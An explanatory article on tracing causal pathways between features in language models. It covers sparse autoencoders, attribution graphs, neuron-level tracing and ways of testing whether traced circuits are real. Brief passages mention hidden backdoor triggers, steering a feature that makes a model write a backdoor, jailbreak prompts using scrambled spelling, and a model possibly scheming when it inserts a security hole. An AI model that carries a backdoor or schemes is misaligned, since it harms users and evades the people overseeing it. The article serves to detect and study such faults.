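# Tracing causal pathways between features in language models to find bias, vulnerabilities and unintended behaviour

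## Features, causal pathways and their proposed uses in safety

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. An automatic training process sets the billions of numbers that govern its behaviour, so nobody writes the steps it takes from a question to an answer or can read them in the finished program as a programmer reads source code. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps, and tracing causal pathways is one of its methods. Researchers break the model's internal activity into *features*, each of which responds to a recognisable property of the text (such as a mention of Texas, a female pronoun or a bug in some code), and then estimate which earlier features cause which later ones. A *causal pathway* is a chain of these causes that leads to the output.

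The link to safety is old for this field. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that creators and users keep discovering what a model can do, including problematic behaviour, even years after its training. They hoped that reverse-engineering a model would explain the known problems and reveal unknown ones.

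### Inside the model

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of alternating attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers process the information at each position using many simple units called neurons. The numbers these parts produce on a particular text are the model's *activations*. At the end, the model converts the last list into a score for every possible next token, and a higher score makes a token more likely.

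Each layer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which starts as the numbers representing the original token. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing of its own. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it, so a single upstream (earlier) feature can feed many downstream (later) ones for unrelated purposes. This sharing causes much of the difficulty in repairing models.

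### Why researchers use features instead of neurons

Few neurons in large language models seem to stand for only one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

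The usual explanation is that a model has more properties to track than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping sets of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in tiny artificial networks, including one with only two dimensions for representing five features. The overlap causes some interference, but it works because features are sparse, meaning that a given text involves only a few of them, so two features that share neurons seldom appear together.

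On this account the meaningful unit is a direction, a particular combination of activity across many neurons. To find these directions, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large pool. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One of the 34 million responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in several languages and in photographs. In a sample of features from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers, which suggests that features do not simply duplicate individual neurons.

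The decomposition is incomplete. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A search through features could likewise miss a fault that has no feature of its own.

### Active, influential, connected

Most experiments use one of two operations. *Ablation* means setting a feature to zero, or to its average value, and running the rest of the model to see what changes. *Steering* means turning a feature up or down while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

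Researchers can use these tools to establish three different things about a feature, but people who write about interpretability often conflate them.

The weakest finding about a feature is that it is **active** on some text. Templeton and colleagues gave their model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it should finish with "Sacramento". They ranked the features by how strongly each was active and, separately, by how much ablating it weakened the model's prediction of the right answer. Only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects. The California feature ranked in the top five by effect but 97th by activity. The researchers admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact count deserves little weight, but it shows how far apart the two rankings can be.

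A stronger finding is that changing the feature alters the output, but a feature can influence the output without making it harmful. When someone asked the same model how to synthesise methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot", by the researchers' estimate, was one that responds to drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. The feature apparently promoted a refusal, so a monitor that flagged every response in which it was active would also flag appropriate refusals like this one.

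Steering shows what a feature can do when it is artificially amplified, but not how much the feature affects the model's output at its ordinary strength, or through what pathway. For example, turning up a feature for gender bias in the professions pushed the model towards female pronouns on the prompt "I asked the nurse a question, and".

Showing a causal pathway requires evidence that one feature acts through a particular later feature. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their map of the computation, "Dallas" features fed "Texas" features, which fed features that promote the answer "Austin". A separate branch ran from "capital" features to features that promote naming a capital in general. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the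 model itself, activity fell in the Texas and Austin features, while the name-a-capital features hardly changed. When they suppressed the "capital" features, activity fell in the name-a-capital features and the Texas features stayed the same. If the suppressed features had only a general effect on the model, the changes would not have been so selective.

Researchers can run the same kind of check in bulk. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment on 300 conversations in which researchers took the 40 strongest estimated links in each map, nudged the earlier features and measured the later ones. The measured changes agreed substantially with the estimates, though testing the strongest links provides little evidence about the weak ones.

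### A worked example

Suppose a model has an upstream feature U1 that responds to female pronouns and another, U2, that responds to hospital words. Both feed a downstream feature D, "nurse", by the rule

D = max(0, 0.8·U1 + 0.6·U2 − 0.2)

and the score for the word "nurse" is 1.5·D. The "max" means only that D cannot drop below zero. On a text about a woman in a hospital, let U1 be 2 and U2 be 1. Then D is 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 2.0, and "nurse" scores 3.0. Write the same text about a man, so that U1 is 0, and the score is 0.6. The pronoun has multiplied it by five, although a pronoun is no evidence of what anyone does in a hospital.

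Suppose also that other parts of the model use U1 to keep pronouns consistent, so that "she" in one sentence does not turn into "he" in the next. A researcher who wants to remove the bias could intervene in several places.

| Intervention | D | Score for "nurse" | Pronoun agreement | Hospital evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.0 | intact | used |
| Remove U1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | damaged | used |
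| Remove U2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | intact | lost |
| Remove U1 and U2 | 0 | 0 | damaged | lost |
| Remove D | 0 | 0 | intact | lost |
| Cut only the link from U1 to D | 0.4 | 0.6 | intact | used |

Removing U1 lowers the score by 2.4 and removing U2 lowers it by 0.9, a total of 3.3, but removing both lowers it by only 3.0. The difference comes from the floor at zero. With both features removed, the sum inside the brackets is −0.2, which the rule raises to 0, and 0.2 times 1.5 is the missing 0.3. The effect of an ablation is therefore not a share of the credit. If it were, the pronoun would be responsible for 80% of the score and the hospital words for 30%, which adds up to 110%. Real models contain many floors and thresholds like this one.

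The three findings are distinct in this example too. U1's value of 2 shows that it is active, and the fall in the score from 3.0 to 0.6 when U1 is removed shows that it influences the score. To show the pathway, a researcher has to observe that removing U1 also lowers D from 2.0 to 0.4, and can then remove U1 while holding D at 2.0. The score stays at 3.0, so U1's whole effect on the score must pass through D.

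Knowing the pathway matters because repairs differ in what they remove besides the bias. Removing D also removes the legitimate hospital evidence, so the model can no longer suggest "nurse" even where the text supports it. Removing U1 everywhere gives the right score for "nurse" but breaks the pronouns. The last repair in the table cuts only the single link, which gives the woman and the man the same score of 0.6 and leaves U1's other effects intact. Someone who tested only the "nurse" score could not tell these last two repairs apart.

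### What the pathways might be good for

Researchers have proposed to use traced pathways to detect a bad computation, to locate its source and to choose a narrow correction.

Tracing causal pathways could help with **detection** because ordinary testing catches only the faults that the test texts trigger. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On similar biographies, a classifier that relies on gender gives the same answers as one that relies on profession, so test scores cannot distinguish them. On a balanced set with all four combinations of gender and profession, the classifier named the right profession 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. For the group it served worst,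 it was right in 24.4% of cases.

Features for gendered language contributed to the decision on every biography. A developer with balanced data would discover this without looking inside the model, but without such data nothing would look wrong from the outside. Marks and colleagues found these features by reading through the traced ones by hand, using no labels from the balanced set.

Examining a model's internals helps more with some hidden faults than with others. The gender features were active during the tests and happened to lead to correct answers, so tracing could reveal them. But if a fault appears only in response to a secret trigger phrase, and no test text contains that phrase, the features that respond to it stay inactive and tracing those runs does not reveal the fault. Somebody would have to search the features directly or switch on suspicious ones. Templeton and colleagues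 did find a feature for backdoors, which are concealed ways into a computer system, and steering it made the model write one into a program. But any model trained on text about backdoors might well have such a feature, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Templeton and colleagues hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", but cautioned that they had not shown any of their features to be useful for that purpose.

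**Locating the source** matters because different faults can produce the same bad output. In the nurse example, a score that is too high could come from the link between U1 and D, from too large a weight between D and the output, or from U1 responding to things other than female pronouns. Each would need a different repair. The source can also be unexpected. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) examined how Google's open model Gemma-2-9B assigns people to professions by race and gender, and found that the influential features responded mostly to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language. A search for features explicitly tied to race or gender would have missed them.

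The **narrow correction** is the most attractive of the three ideas, but also the one for which the nurse example most overstates how well the method works. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) give an early real case in *Circuit Breaking*. They worked on GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, and with links between whole attention heads and MLP layers, which are much coarser units than features. As the table explains, a component that does several jobs has several connections, so they cut individual links to spare the harmless ones. An automatic search picked 12 of 11,611 links. Removing them lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations on the worst prompts from 0.944 to a still high 0.567, on a scale from 0 to 1, and barely reduced its ability to predict ordinary text. Plain retraining against toxic text lowered toxicity to 0.008, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary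 text that followed a toxic passage.

How cleanly a harmful pathway can be cut depends on how separate it is from everything else the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *TraceRouter* (2026) proposes following a harmful feature downstream and intervening along its whole path. It infers from the well-preserved output of the edited models that harmful pathways are functionally independent of useful ones, but the supporting results concern nudity in image generators and are too weak to justify the phrase "conclusively proving". *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) examined language models and a more diffuse fault, the tendency to continue sentences about "us" more kindly than sentences about "them". In Llama-3 8B, disrupting the top 1% of links lowered the bias score by 35.6%, against 9.9% for an equal number of random links, so the tracing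 had found links that contribute to the bias. But the same intervention badly damaged the model's grammar judgements, common-sense completions and prediction of ordinary text. These links, like those of Li and colleagues, join whole components, and links between features might separate more cleanly. Still, the nurse example assumes that the link from U1 to D carries only the bias, and researchers would have to check this in a real model.

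## How causal pathways between features are traced

In the nurse example, a researcher could remove each of the two upstream features in turn and see how the score changes. A real model can have millions of features, and many are active on any given text, so removing them one at a time usually takes too long. Researchers instead estimate most of the effects from a few runs of the model, then check the important ones directly. The methods differ in how they estimate the effects and which units they trace.

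### Measuring the effect of one value

Suppose a researcher wants to know how an internal value a affects some output measure m. The researcher runs the model on one text, x, and on a second text that differs from it in one respect. The *indirect effect* of a is

m(x | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x)

where a_patch is the value that a has on the second text. The "do" means that the researcher forces a to that value during the run on x and lets everything downstream recompute. Marks and colleagues give the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", with m as the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". If copying one neuron's value from the plural run into the singular run raises m a lot, that neuron helps the model to choose the verb. If there is no natural second text, they set a to zero, which is ordinary ablation.

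The exact calculation needs a separate run for every value. *Attribution patching* avoids this by using the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes when a changes very slightly. A single backward pass, a calculation that works from the output back towards the input, gives the gradients for all the values at once. The estimate is

(gradient of m with respect to a, measured on x) × (a_patch − a)

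and two forward runs plus one backward pass provide it for every feature in the model.

This works well if m responds linearly to a, but it can fail badly near a threshold. In the nurse example, U1 and U2 are both 0 for a text about a man who is nowhere near a hospital. D is then at its minimum, and a tiny change in U1 doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore 0, so attribution patching estimates that the female pronouns have no effect. But setting U1 to 2 raises D to 1.4 and the score to 2.1.

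*Integrated gradients* reduces the problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values:

(average gradient of m at N points between a_patch and a) × (a_patch − a)

With ten points, U1 takes the values 2.0, 1.8, ..., 0.2. D is above its floor at the first nine, where the gradient is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and below it at the last, where the gradient is 0. The average gradient is 1.08, so the estimated effect is 2.16, close to the true effect of 2.1.

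Integrated gradients needs about ten times as many backward passes as attribution patching. Researchers also cannot compute it simultaneously for two values when one is downstream of the other, so the amount of computation grows with the model's depth as well. Marks and colleagues could use it because they worked on Pythia-70M, an open model with only 70 million parameters. They compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did significantly better there, probably because early values pass through more nonlinear functions on the way to the output. Features that respond to individual words tend to be in early layers, so attribution patching may underestimate the influence of a name or a pronoun.

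### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues turned these estimates into an algorithm for finding a feature circuit. They begin by training SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers and on the residual stream throughout the model. Each SAE rewrites an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each v is a feature's direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current text, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Because ε is included, the right-hand side equals x exactly. The researchers can therefore substitute it for x inside the model without changing any output, and then compute gradients for the individual features. The leftover ε becomes an error node. In Pythia-70M it accounted for roughly 1–15% of the variation in the activations.

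The method then estimates the indirect effect of every feature and error node at every token position, and keeps those whose effect exceeds a chosen threshold in absolute value.

The next step estimates the effect of each link from an upstream node u to a downstream node d by multiplying three numbers: how strongly m responds to d, how strongly d responds to u, and how much u differs between the two texts. In the nurse example, removing U1 from the text about the woman in the hospital gives 1.5 × 0.8 × (0 − 2) = −2.4, the estimated change in the score when only the link from U1 to D is cut. Links between residual-stream features in neighbouring layers need a correction, because some of the influence travels through the attention and MLP layers in between. The researchers subtract that part to avoid counting it twice. A second threshold removes the weak links.

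Finally, researchers pool the results over many texts. If all the sentences follow one template, the subject is always at the same position, so researchers can average each effect separately at each position. Positions don't correspond across ordinary texts such as biographies, so researchers add up a feature's effects over all the positions in each text and then average over texts. With either method, a feature that raises m on half the texts and lowers it on the other half can get an average score near zero and be left out of the circuit.

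Marks and colleagues tested the algorithm on subject-verb agreement. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model has to ignore "managers" and choose a singular verb to go with "athlete". To see how much of this ability a circuit C captures, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the score of the whole model and m(∅) is the score with every node set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with no information about the particular sentence. To measure *completeness*, they applied the same formula to everything except the circuit. Here the ideal is 0, because a higher number means that the rest of the model can still do some of the task.

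Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half of it. These figures exclude the earliest layers, where components tend to handle particular words, so there is little reason to expect a circuit there to carry over to sentences with different words.

The comparison is unfair to neurons, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. A neuron contributes one number, while an error node contains a vector covering everything the SAE missed at that point in the model. A circuit of 100 nodes that includes some error nodes can therefore carry much more information than 100 neurons can. When the researchers removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance fell severely, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP layers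 did less damage. Their completeness result is harder to dismiss, because ablating a few features eliminated the model's ability even with all the error nodes left in place, whereas the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

A circuit that a person can read may also not perform well. To study the "athlete" sentences closely, the researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. Those nodes suggest a sensible procedure in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs directly, while others detect the end of the clause about the managers and carry the singular or plural information there. But this circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it leaves out most of what the model does on these sentences.

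### Attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations on either side of an MLP layer but not the calculation in between, so a link through the layer still has to be estimated using the gradient of a nonlinear function. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the layer's output from its input using sparse features. Once the transcoder replaces the layer, one feature's direct contribution to the next can be calculated by multiplication. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used transcoders this way and needed only one forward and one backward pass to find and evaluate a circuit. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a related method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which was used to make the maps of Claude 3.5 Haiku that the Dallas example comes from.

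Some researchers trace these pathways with *cross-layer transcoders*, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same information often appears as a long chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one such chain had seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in layer 1. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it can misrepresent the model. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, and if the real model does this, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it.

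The replacement model is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for the transcoder. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Because the two models often disagree, the researchers build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in at every layer and position, and they freeze both the *attention patterns*, which are how much each token draws from each earlier token, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations. The local model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

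With those quantities frozen, the weight of a link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the effective weight, meaning the amount that one unit of the source adds to the target's input through all the direct routes between them.

This example uses invented numbers to calculate the weight of one link in a model whose residual stream has only two numbers per token. A "Digital" feature is active on the word "Digital" with strength 5. For each unit of activation, it writes (2, 1) to the stream at layer 3 and (1, 0) at layer 4, a total of (3, 1). At layer 5, an attention head at the last token gives 50% of its attention to "Digital" and scales what it copies by 0.8, so (1.2, 0.4) reaches the last token. A feature there that promotes words starting with D reads the stream with weights (0.2, 0.1). The effective weight is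 1.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the link weight is 5 × 0.28 = 1.4. If the D feature's other incoming links add up to 0.6, its total input is 2.0, and "Digital" provides 70% of it.

The calculation treats the head's 50% attention to "Digital" as fixed. If that attention had been only 20%, the link weight would have been 0.56, but the graph would not show why the head attended more or less.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each connect to features that promote the right letter in the right place, and those features connect to "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it matters mainly by affecting attention patterns, which the method leaves out.

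Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute values of the link weights and rescale them so the weights into each node add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its link weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, and then the links responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the links. On another acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, which covered 70% of the input to the important nodes, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and covered 87%.

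People then group the remaining features by hand. Three different features were active on "Digital", each for different capitalisations and contexts, but only the word's initial D mattered for this prompt. Some grouping is unavoidable because features are often narrower than the concept a researcher cares about. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed each of twelve prompts with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. The researchers found no automatic grouping method good enough for their purposes, so the simple diagrams in the paper depend on their judgement. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour those diagrams explain, partly because the diagrams leave out uninteresting but necessary features such as "this is a math problem".

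The last step is to check the graph by intervening in the original model. The researchers usually reverse the sign of a whole group of features, a stronger intervention than ablation, and see whether the downstream groups change as the graph predicts. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as predicted. On the sum 36 + 59, they suppressed the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for a number ending in 6. The features for the approximate size of the answer mostly stayed active, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers. The 98 would fit the model having added 9 to 9, but suppressing the 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. For each group they also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and they kept the attention patterns frozen throughout.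 The checks are therefore better evidence of the direction of an influence than of its usual size.

The method fails completely on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a program that searches files for passwords, scrambling the spelling and capitals to disguise the request. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source. This is a serious problem for safety work, because people who attack models often use strange text, and a transcoder is likely to do worst on text unlike its training data. The graphs also show only active features by default. If the important event is one feature switching another off, a researcher has to guess which inactive feature to add.

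Training the transcoder takes the most computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Google's open model Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and that one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,844 hours. Other researchers can skip this step by using transcoders that are already trained. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making the graphs and an interface on the website Neuronpedia for exploring them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe the library in *circuit-tracer* (2025) and tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Ready-made transcoders are available for Gemma 2 2B, a small Llama model and Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Tracing Gemma 2 2B requires a graphics card with about 15 GB of memory, but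 Neuronpedia users don't need a card or any code.

Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B. They found Texas features in the graph, multiplied them by −4, and raised California features to ten times their original strength. The model's top answer changed from Austin (44% probability) to Sacramento (30%). They also noted in November 2025 that there were case studies of refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), but no systematic study of either using circuits.

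### Tracing neurons directly

If the model's own neurons were good enough units, researchers would not need to train a transcoder or accept error nodes. The agreement test on Pythia-70M seemed to show that they were not, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons had put neurons at an unfair disadvantage in two ways.

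An MLP layer spreads its input over a large set of neurons, applies a curved function to each separately, and then mixes the results to produce its output. One handicap of earlier comparisons was that they traced this mixed output. Arora and colleagues traced the values before the mixing, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They suggest that training tends to align meaningful properties with individual neurons at this stage, because the curved function acts on each neuron separately, and that the mixing destroys this alignment.

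The other handicap was integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats each curved function as a straight line whose slope is the ratio of output to input on the current text, and also holds the attention patterns fixed. RelP needs one backward pass, while their integrated-gradients calculation used ten. They still tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

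With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task, and circuits of SAE features in the same model were no smaller. This undermines the older claim that features give much smaller circuits than neurons, although the figure of 1,500 neurons came from a different model and is not directly comparable. The method also worked when Arora and colleagues gave it single sentences instead of matched pairs. This helps with finding unknown faults, because a researcher who does not know the fault cannot write a matching sentence that lacks it.

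A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to get above 80% faithfulness. On the question about Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoders. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. But the labels are imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is described as "words ending in 'un'". In their best single result, adjusting one neuron alone, which is involved in naming capitals, made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of their 50 questions.

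It is still unclear whether transcoders justify the resources they require. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly beat neurons on both interpretability and graph quality. But they tested neurons only after setting all the weakly active ones to zero, and Arora and colleagues object that the study omits the obvious comparison with unmodified neurons.

### Tracing why a model attends where it does

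Attribution graphs and neuron-level tracing both treat attention patterns as fixed, but sometimes the attention pattern is the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. They had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the letter B on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct.

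An attention head computes a *query* for the current token and a *key* for each token it could draw on, then compares them to determine how much to attend to each one. Queries and keys are both built from features, so the attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. In principle, a researcher can find which pairs raised the score, such as "the current word is Aunt" paired with "the previous word was Aunt". But with about a hundred active features at each position, a single head comparing two positions has around 10,000 pairs. Several heads may also produce an effect together, in which case no single head fully explains it.

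Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add the results to attribution graphs. This fills part of the gap, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note that the resulting explanations are often complicated because the computation is spread over many heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) tries to reduce the number of things to examine by splitting the space in which queries and keys are compared into a few readable components. A head attends strongly when the query and key align within one of these components. In large language models, the method found components for categories of meaning and for *binding*, which is how a model tracks which things belong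 together.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes what an attention head does with the information it collects, using rules of the form "if a appears somewhere before b, make this output feature more (or less) likely". Such rules are easier to read than a table of weights, but they depend on having good features.

### Training models that are easier to trace

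All these methods are meant to simplify a model after training. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections. A link in a circuit from one of these models is an actual connection in the model rather than an estimate made on a particular text. The circuits also include the parts of the attention heads that determine which tokens each head attends to.

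For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task when every other node was fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 links. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. The researchers picked this circuit for detailed study because it looked simple, and the circuits for harder tasks were messier.

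Gao and colleagues used another circuit to find a weakness that they could exploit. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It estimates the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out the outer closing bracket, and it did. Very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. The fault is trivial, but it shows that a circuit traced in one model can be used to predict a failure in that model and in others.

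These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers think the models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. As a possible way round this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that convert the activations of each into those of the other. In one test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and carried the change across the bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar test on colons had a weaker effect, and both tests involved a model with only four layers.

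The table compares the main approaches.

| Method | Unit | What it covers | Main cost | What it leaves unexplained | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature circuits | SAE features and error nodes | One behaviour over a set of texts | Training SAEs throughout the model; about ten backward passes per estimate with integrated gradients | Error nodes; effects that cancel in the average | Public code, data and SAEs for Pythia-70M |
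| Attribution graphs | Transcoder features and error nodes | Usually one prompt and its next token | Training transcoders; labelling and grouping by hand | Attention patterns, error nodes, inactive features | circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia |
| Neuron-level tracing | Single MLP neurons | One prompt or a set of texts | One backward pass to score the neurons, more for the links; no extra training | Attention patterns; neurons with several meanings | Public code |
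| Query-key tracing | Pairs of features | Why a head attends to a token | The number of pairs, which multiplies quickly | Patterns spread over many heads | Not in circuit-tracer as of November 2025 |
| Weight-sparse models | Single neurons and channels | One simple task, including attention | 100–1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model | Existing large models, apart from early work with bridges | Public models, circuits and viewer |

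## Tests of whether a traced pathway is real and useful

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how a model works. It can contain the right features but the wrong links between them, or be correct for one prompt and wrong for another. Someone relying on a traced pathway may need evidence for up to five claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Test | Evidence against it |
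|---|---|---|
| The feature is active | Run the model on the text and read off the feature's value | The feature is inactive, or just as active on unrelated texts |
| Changing the feature changes the behaviour | Ablate or steer it, then do the same to other features that are about as active | The other features have an equally large effect |
| The feature acts through a particular downstream feature | Change the upstream feature while holding the downstream one at its original value | The behaviour changes as much as it did before |
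| The result holds on new prompts | Repeat the interventions on wordings and subjects that played no part in finding the pathway | The effect shrinks or changes direction |
| Acting on the pathway beats a cheaper method | Compare it with a prompt, a simple classifier or retraining, at equal harm to the model's other abilities | The cheaper method does as well or better |

The comparison with other features matters because ablating almost any active feature disturbs the model a little. The condition of equal harm matters because a method can usually remove a behaviour if damage to the rest of the model is ignored. Li and colleagues' toxicity experiment, for example, doesn't show whether cutting links is better than retraining, because the two did different amounts of damage. A test of that would need to cut more links, or retrain less, until the damage was the same.

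### What each use requires

**Detection** requires a feature whose activity tracks the fault on new texts better than a simpler detector does. The feature doesn't have to influence the behaviour, just as a thermometer can reveal a fever without causing it.

**Locating the source** of a fault requires interventions, including the test that holds the downstream feature fixed. The result also needs to hold on other prompts if the fault is general, but not if the question is only why the model did something on one occasion.

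The most important evidence for a **correction** is that it works on new prompts and outperforms alternatives that do the same amount of damage to the model's other abilities. A developer could in principle show both without knowing the pathway. But the developer needs to know the pathway if the correction cuts a particular link in it, and knowing it also helps in guessing which other abilities to check for damage.

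It is much harder to give an **assurance that no fault exists**. Even if a researcher proved all five claims for every pathway in a graph, the fault could lie in a pathway the graph leaves out because the features don't capture it or no test text activated it. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has stopped aiming for this kind of proof. It considers interpretability good for qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise", and prefers to gather evidence about a single incident, such as whether a model that put a security hole into code was scheming or merely confused.

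### How the tests can mislead

An ablation that changes nothing, as has happened in studies of jailbreaks, is weak evidence that the feature plays no part, because another feature may be enough to produce the same result. Suppose the score for an answer is max(A, B), the larger of two feature values, and both are 1. Ablating either feature alone leaves the score at 1, so a researcher who tests one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though ablating both lowers the score to 0. Ablating features together solves this, but 100 active features make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

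The same rule shows that a behaviour can have more than one circuit. With B ablated, A alone keeps the score at 1, so the circuit {A} has a faithfulness of 1. So does {B} when A is ablated. Two researchers could therefore publish different circuits for one behaviour, each with perfect faithfulness. The completeness test would show that both are incomplete, because the model can still do the whole task after either circuit is removed. But if both circuits also included a later feature that A and B feed into, removing either circuit would remove that feature and drop the score to 0, so both would look complete.

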